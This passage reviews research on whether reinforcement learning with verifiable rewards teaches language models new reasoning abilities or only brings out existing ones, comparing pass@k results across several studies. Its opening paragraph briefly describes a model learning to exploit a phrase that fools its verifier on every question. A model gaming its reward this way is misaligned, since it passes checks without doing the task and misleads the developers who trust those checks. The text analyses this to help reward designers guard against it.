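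The results give reward designers reason to worry less about the overall error rate and more about which errors a model could repeat. A verifier that misjudges 10% of answers at random is probably safer than one that misjudges 1% because a certain phrase fools it on every question. Finding such a phrase before the model learns to exploit it takes deliberate effort, such as searching for responses that fool the verifier and comparing its judgments with a more reliable check throughout training.

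## Does an accurate reward teach abilities the base model lacks?

A model can learn a lot from a reward that is wrong 40% of the time, which is easier to understand if the model already had most of the ability it needed. This suggests that a crude reward might be enough if training only brings out existing abilities, but that accuracy should matter more if training can add new ones. Both claims are plausible but need testing, and so does whether training adds abilities at all.

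### What would count as a new ability

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no correct solution is strictly impossible for it before training. A new ability therefore has to mean one that training moves from practically out of reach to usable. If a model would have solved a problem once in a billion attempts and now solves it half the time, few people would object to calling that new. If it used to succeed once in 20 attempts, it has only become more reliable. The disputed cases lie in between, and where the line falls depends on how many attempts we are willing to count. (Mao and colleagues' definition of reachability has a stated training budget for a similar reason.)

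Improvements on individual steps can also add up to a new ability. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time, even though none of the steps is new to it.

A convincing demonstration that an accurate reward teaches new abilities would start with problems that the base model fails to solve in a large, stated number of attempts, even with a good prompt and a scorer that ignores format. The trained model would then solve those problems regularly, with sound reasoning, in several independent runs. The problems would have to be newer than the model and absent from the training set, and their answers would have to be hard to guess. None of the main studies meets all of these conditions.

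### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, for example, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

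They also followed the change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
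| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

The lists of solved problems show the same thing. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

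Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model however many attempts each was given. So pass@k can detect an expansion in ability when a model learns from outside solutions.

However, pass@k is weaker evidence than these results suggest. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it may not be zero. A correct answer may also be a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer to about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

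Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem that models can guess correct answers. They note that a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, and the base models caught up with the trained models in programming too. They also read the solutions to mathematics problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6.

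### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even careful readers can miss a flawed derivation. Yue and colleagues print one base-model solution as correct even though it contains two arithmetic errors. The problem, from the AIME, asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where the correct figure, 437 + 2 × 234, is 905. The errors cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73. This could be luck, or the model could have partly remembered the answer to a problem it had seen before.

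Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases make base models look more capable than they are. They count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If q is the probability of getting both right in one attempt, their measure for a problem is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k=1-(1-q)^k$$

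where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2% of attempts but reasons soundly to it in only 0.1%. Its pass@256 is 99.4%, while the stricter measure gives 22.6%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

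Training made little difference on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could already reason its way to most answers given enough attempts. It brought no improvement on MinervaMath. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's many physics problems and free-form answers, since the training set contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The stricter measure depends on the accuracy of its judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that checked each solution several times. Wen and colleagues read cases in which a model had occasionally reached the right answer but the judge had rejected all of its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. This makes it less likely that the judge rejected sound reasoning from the base model, but it doesn't rule out that the judge accepted flawed reasoning from the trained model.

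Their programming results don't depend on a judge. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a distilled Qwen model further trained with verifiable rewards, beat its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Skywork-OR1 showed a similar advantage, which came entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with two other trained coding models, so the outcome must depend on the model or its training.

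Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. An answer check is in effect an imperfect verifier of reasoning, so we can describe it with the same difference in acceptance rates that measures any noisy verifier:

$$J_{\text{reasoning}}=P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{sound reasoning})-P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{unsound reasoning})$$

If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, the difference is 0.8, and rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning itself. The difference is smaller when answers are easy to guess or remember, so even a perfectly accurate answer key can be a weak reward for reasoning.

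### New successes behind a falling average

Some problems can become newly solvable during training even if pass@256 falls, because the average combines gains and losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 MATH problems. Before training, they identified test problems that the model failed in all 256 attempts, and they retested these after each epoch. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could once solve.

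They explain the losses with a short calculation. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is 256 when p is zero and practically zero when p is 1/8. So once a model gets a problem right in one of eight rollouts, more training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. The training can still make the model's solutions more alike, which reduces its successes on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

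If this explanation is right, training only on problems with no successful rollouts should avoid the loss. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues did this, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout fails, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. This made the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifted probability to other answers, including correct ones.

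This is good evidence that training can add some successes while pass@256 falls, but weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model that can solve a problem 5% of the time usually fails all eight rollouts. Going from 0 successes in 256 attempts to 1 could also easily be luck. If the success rate hasn't changed and the two sets of attempts contain one success in total, there is a 50% chance that it is in the later set. With five successes, the chance that all of them are in the later set is about 3%.

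Chen, Zheng and colleagues then built a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions out of 30, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the method's pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. Each method was trained only once.

### Learning what a model rarely does

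Clay and colleagues used their film-quotation task to test how training depends on the starting probability of a behaviour. They also made "primed" copies of each model by fine-tuning them on the quotation first. With a pass-or-fail reward, the models produced the quotation this often:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, primed | 42.8% | 100.0% |
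| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, primed | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, primed | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The model that started at 3.5% made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues say the model that started at 0.5% failed entirely, although its rate rose about twentyfold. The primed copies show that the small models could learn the quotation from the same reward once they produced it often enough.

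Partial credit worked far better for some rare behaviours, including the 0.5% model's quotation and the AIME problem that another model solved in 3.9% of attempts. Clay and colleagues therefore argue, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that a detailed and correct reward can teach a model behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model.

But these were existing abilities by Yue and colleagues' measure. A model that produces the quotation 0.5% of the time has about a 71% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts, and one that solves the AIME problem 3.9% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training. It did not learn to produce it, even with partial credit.

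Clay and colleagues have some evidence of new combinations. On the AIME problem, the trained model assembled partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used for priming. The copy they trained to avoid the correct answer apparently recovered much of the reasoning too, since its average reward of about 0.6 was the most a response could get without the right answer.

The tasks are too artificial to support much broader conclusions. One is a single sentence and the other a single problem, and Clay and colleagues tested each model on the task it had trained on. The partial credit for the AIME problem was also unusually specific. The designers knew that 118 was a common near miss and gave it 0.6, while the correct answer, 117, earned 1. A model can learn to write 117 without getting better at any other problem.

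### Borrowing a few decisions

Another way to find out what training adds is to transfer small parts of a trained model's behaviour to its base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Both models receive the same text at each step. If the same next token is most likely under both, the base model samples as usual. Otherwise, the trained model supplies the token.

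They tested this on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and compared it with simpler changes to the base model:

| How the response was written | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
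| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of its advantage over the base model. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, and the lowest figure came from a Llama pair. At 4%, a typical response still contains about 250 tokens from the trained model, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Responses also became nearly twice as long.

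The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain from training. Forcing it to write "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. "Wait" seems to help only when there is something to check. Most of the later replacements were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell which improved the reasoning.

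On this evidence, the base model can carry out most of a solution when it is steered at the right points. This fits the elicitation view, but the steering came from a model trained with accurate rewards. Using the base model's own top choices at the same points recovered much less of the gain.

In a separate, larger run, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The combination runs two models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal computation. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that training creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model. The results do show that a trained model can have learned useful choices even when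 its own pass@256 is no better than the base model's.

### Does longer training change the answer?

The runs behind these findings were short. Yue and colleagues' table stops at 450 steps, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained for 140, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues report that Liu's group suspects earlier experiments kept to one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. They also report that Liu's group saw new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged a drop in pass@k.

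*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives mixed evidence on longer training. The researchers restarted a run whose scores had apparently levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps. Accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved every one of them within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. However, these problems are easy, so the result is weak evidence about what training might do on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

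The order of the training problems may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model's when it follows a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems. In principle, practice on easier problems could help a model solve harder ones often enough for the reward to reinforce its correct solutions.

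For factual questions, the evidence favours elicitation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a large lead over their base models at up to 64 attempts, but the lead consistently narrowed as the number approached 256. It interprets this to mean that training makes stored facts easier to recall and mostly doesn't add new ones. This makes sense because a pass-or-fail reward can confirm a date the model guesses but can't supply one it never guesses. In reasoning, by contrast, a model can build a new solution from steps it already knows.

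*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, suggests that training sharpens behaviour where the base model already succeeds but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This fits most of the results. But none of these pass@k comparisons uses a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how far training extends a model's competence in a commercial laboratory's largest runs.

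### How much accuracy does each kind of learning need?

Even if training only brought out existing abilities, a crude reward would not always be enough. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 10% of the new Omni-MATH problems in one attempt and 69% within 256 attempts. Much of its ability was therefore in correct answers it rarely gave. A reward that strengthens the model's usual behaviour will tend to make those answers rarer. Accurate rewards did not bring out all of this ability either. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

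Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model improves when its usual behaviour is strengthened without any reward. They used power sampling, which favours responses that are already likely under the base model, here by raising their probabilities to the fourth power. This recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, depending on the model, but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The length limit may partly explain the AIME result, since 22.4% of the power-sampling responses ended without an answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if a model's most likely responses tend to be right on familiar problems but not on hard ones.

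The other half of the rule holds up better, because a new ability starts out rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts will contain a right answer, while 7.7% will contain a wrong answer that earns the reward. If the verifier's errors are random, each right answer is still 100 times as likely to be rewarded as each wrong one, so the model could learn eventually. But if the verifier keeps accepting the same mistake, the model will usually be rewarded for that mistake long before it produces a right answer.

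How accurate a reward must be also depends on what it has to identify. Clay and colleagues' partial credit worked because someone knew which intermediate results mattered. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' penalties needed only a checker that could reliably recognize failure, not a correct solution. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that on hard problems, an answer key may reward good reasoning only if the answers are difficult to guess. In all three cases, accuracy matters most when correct solutions are rare, whether we call the result a new ability or one the model already had but almost never used.
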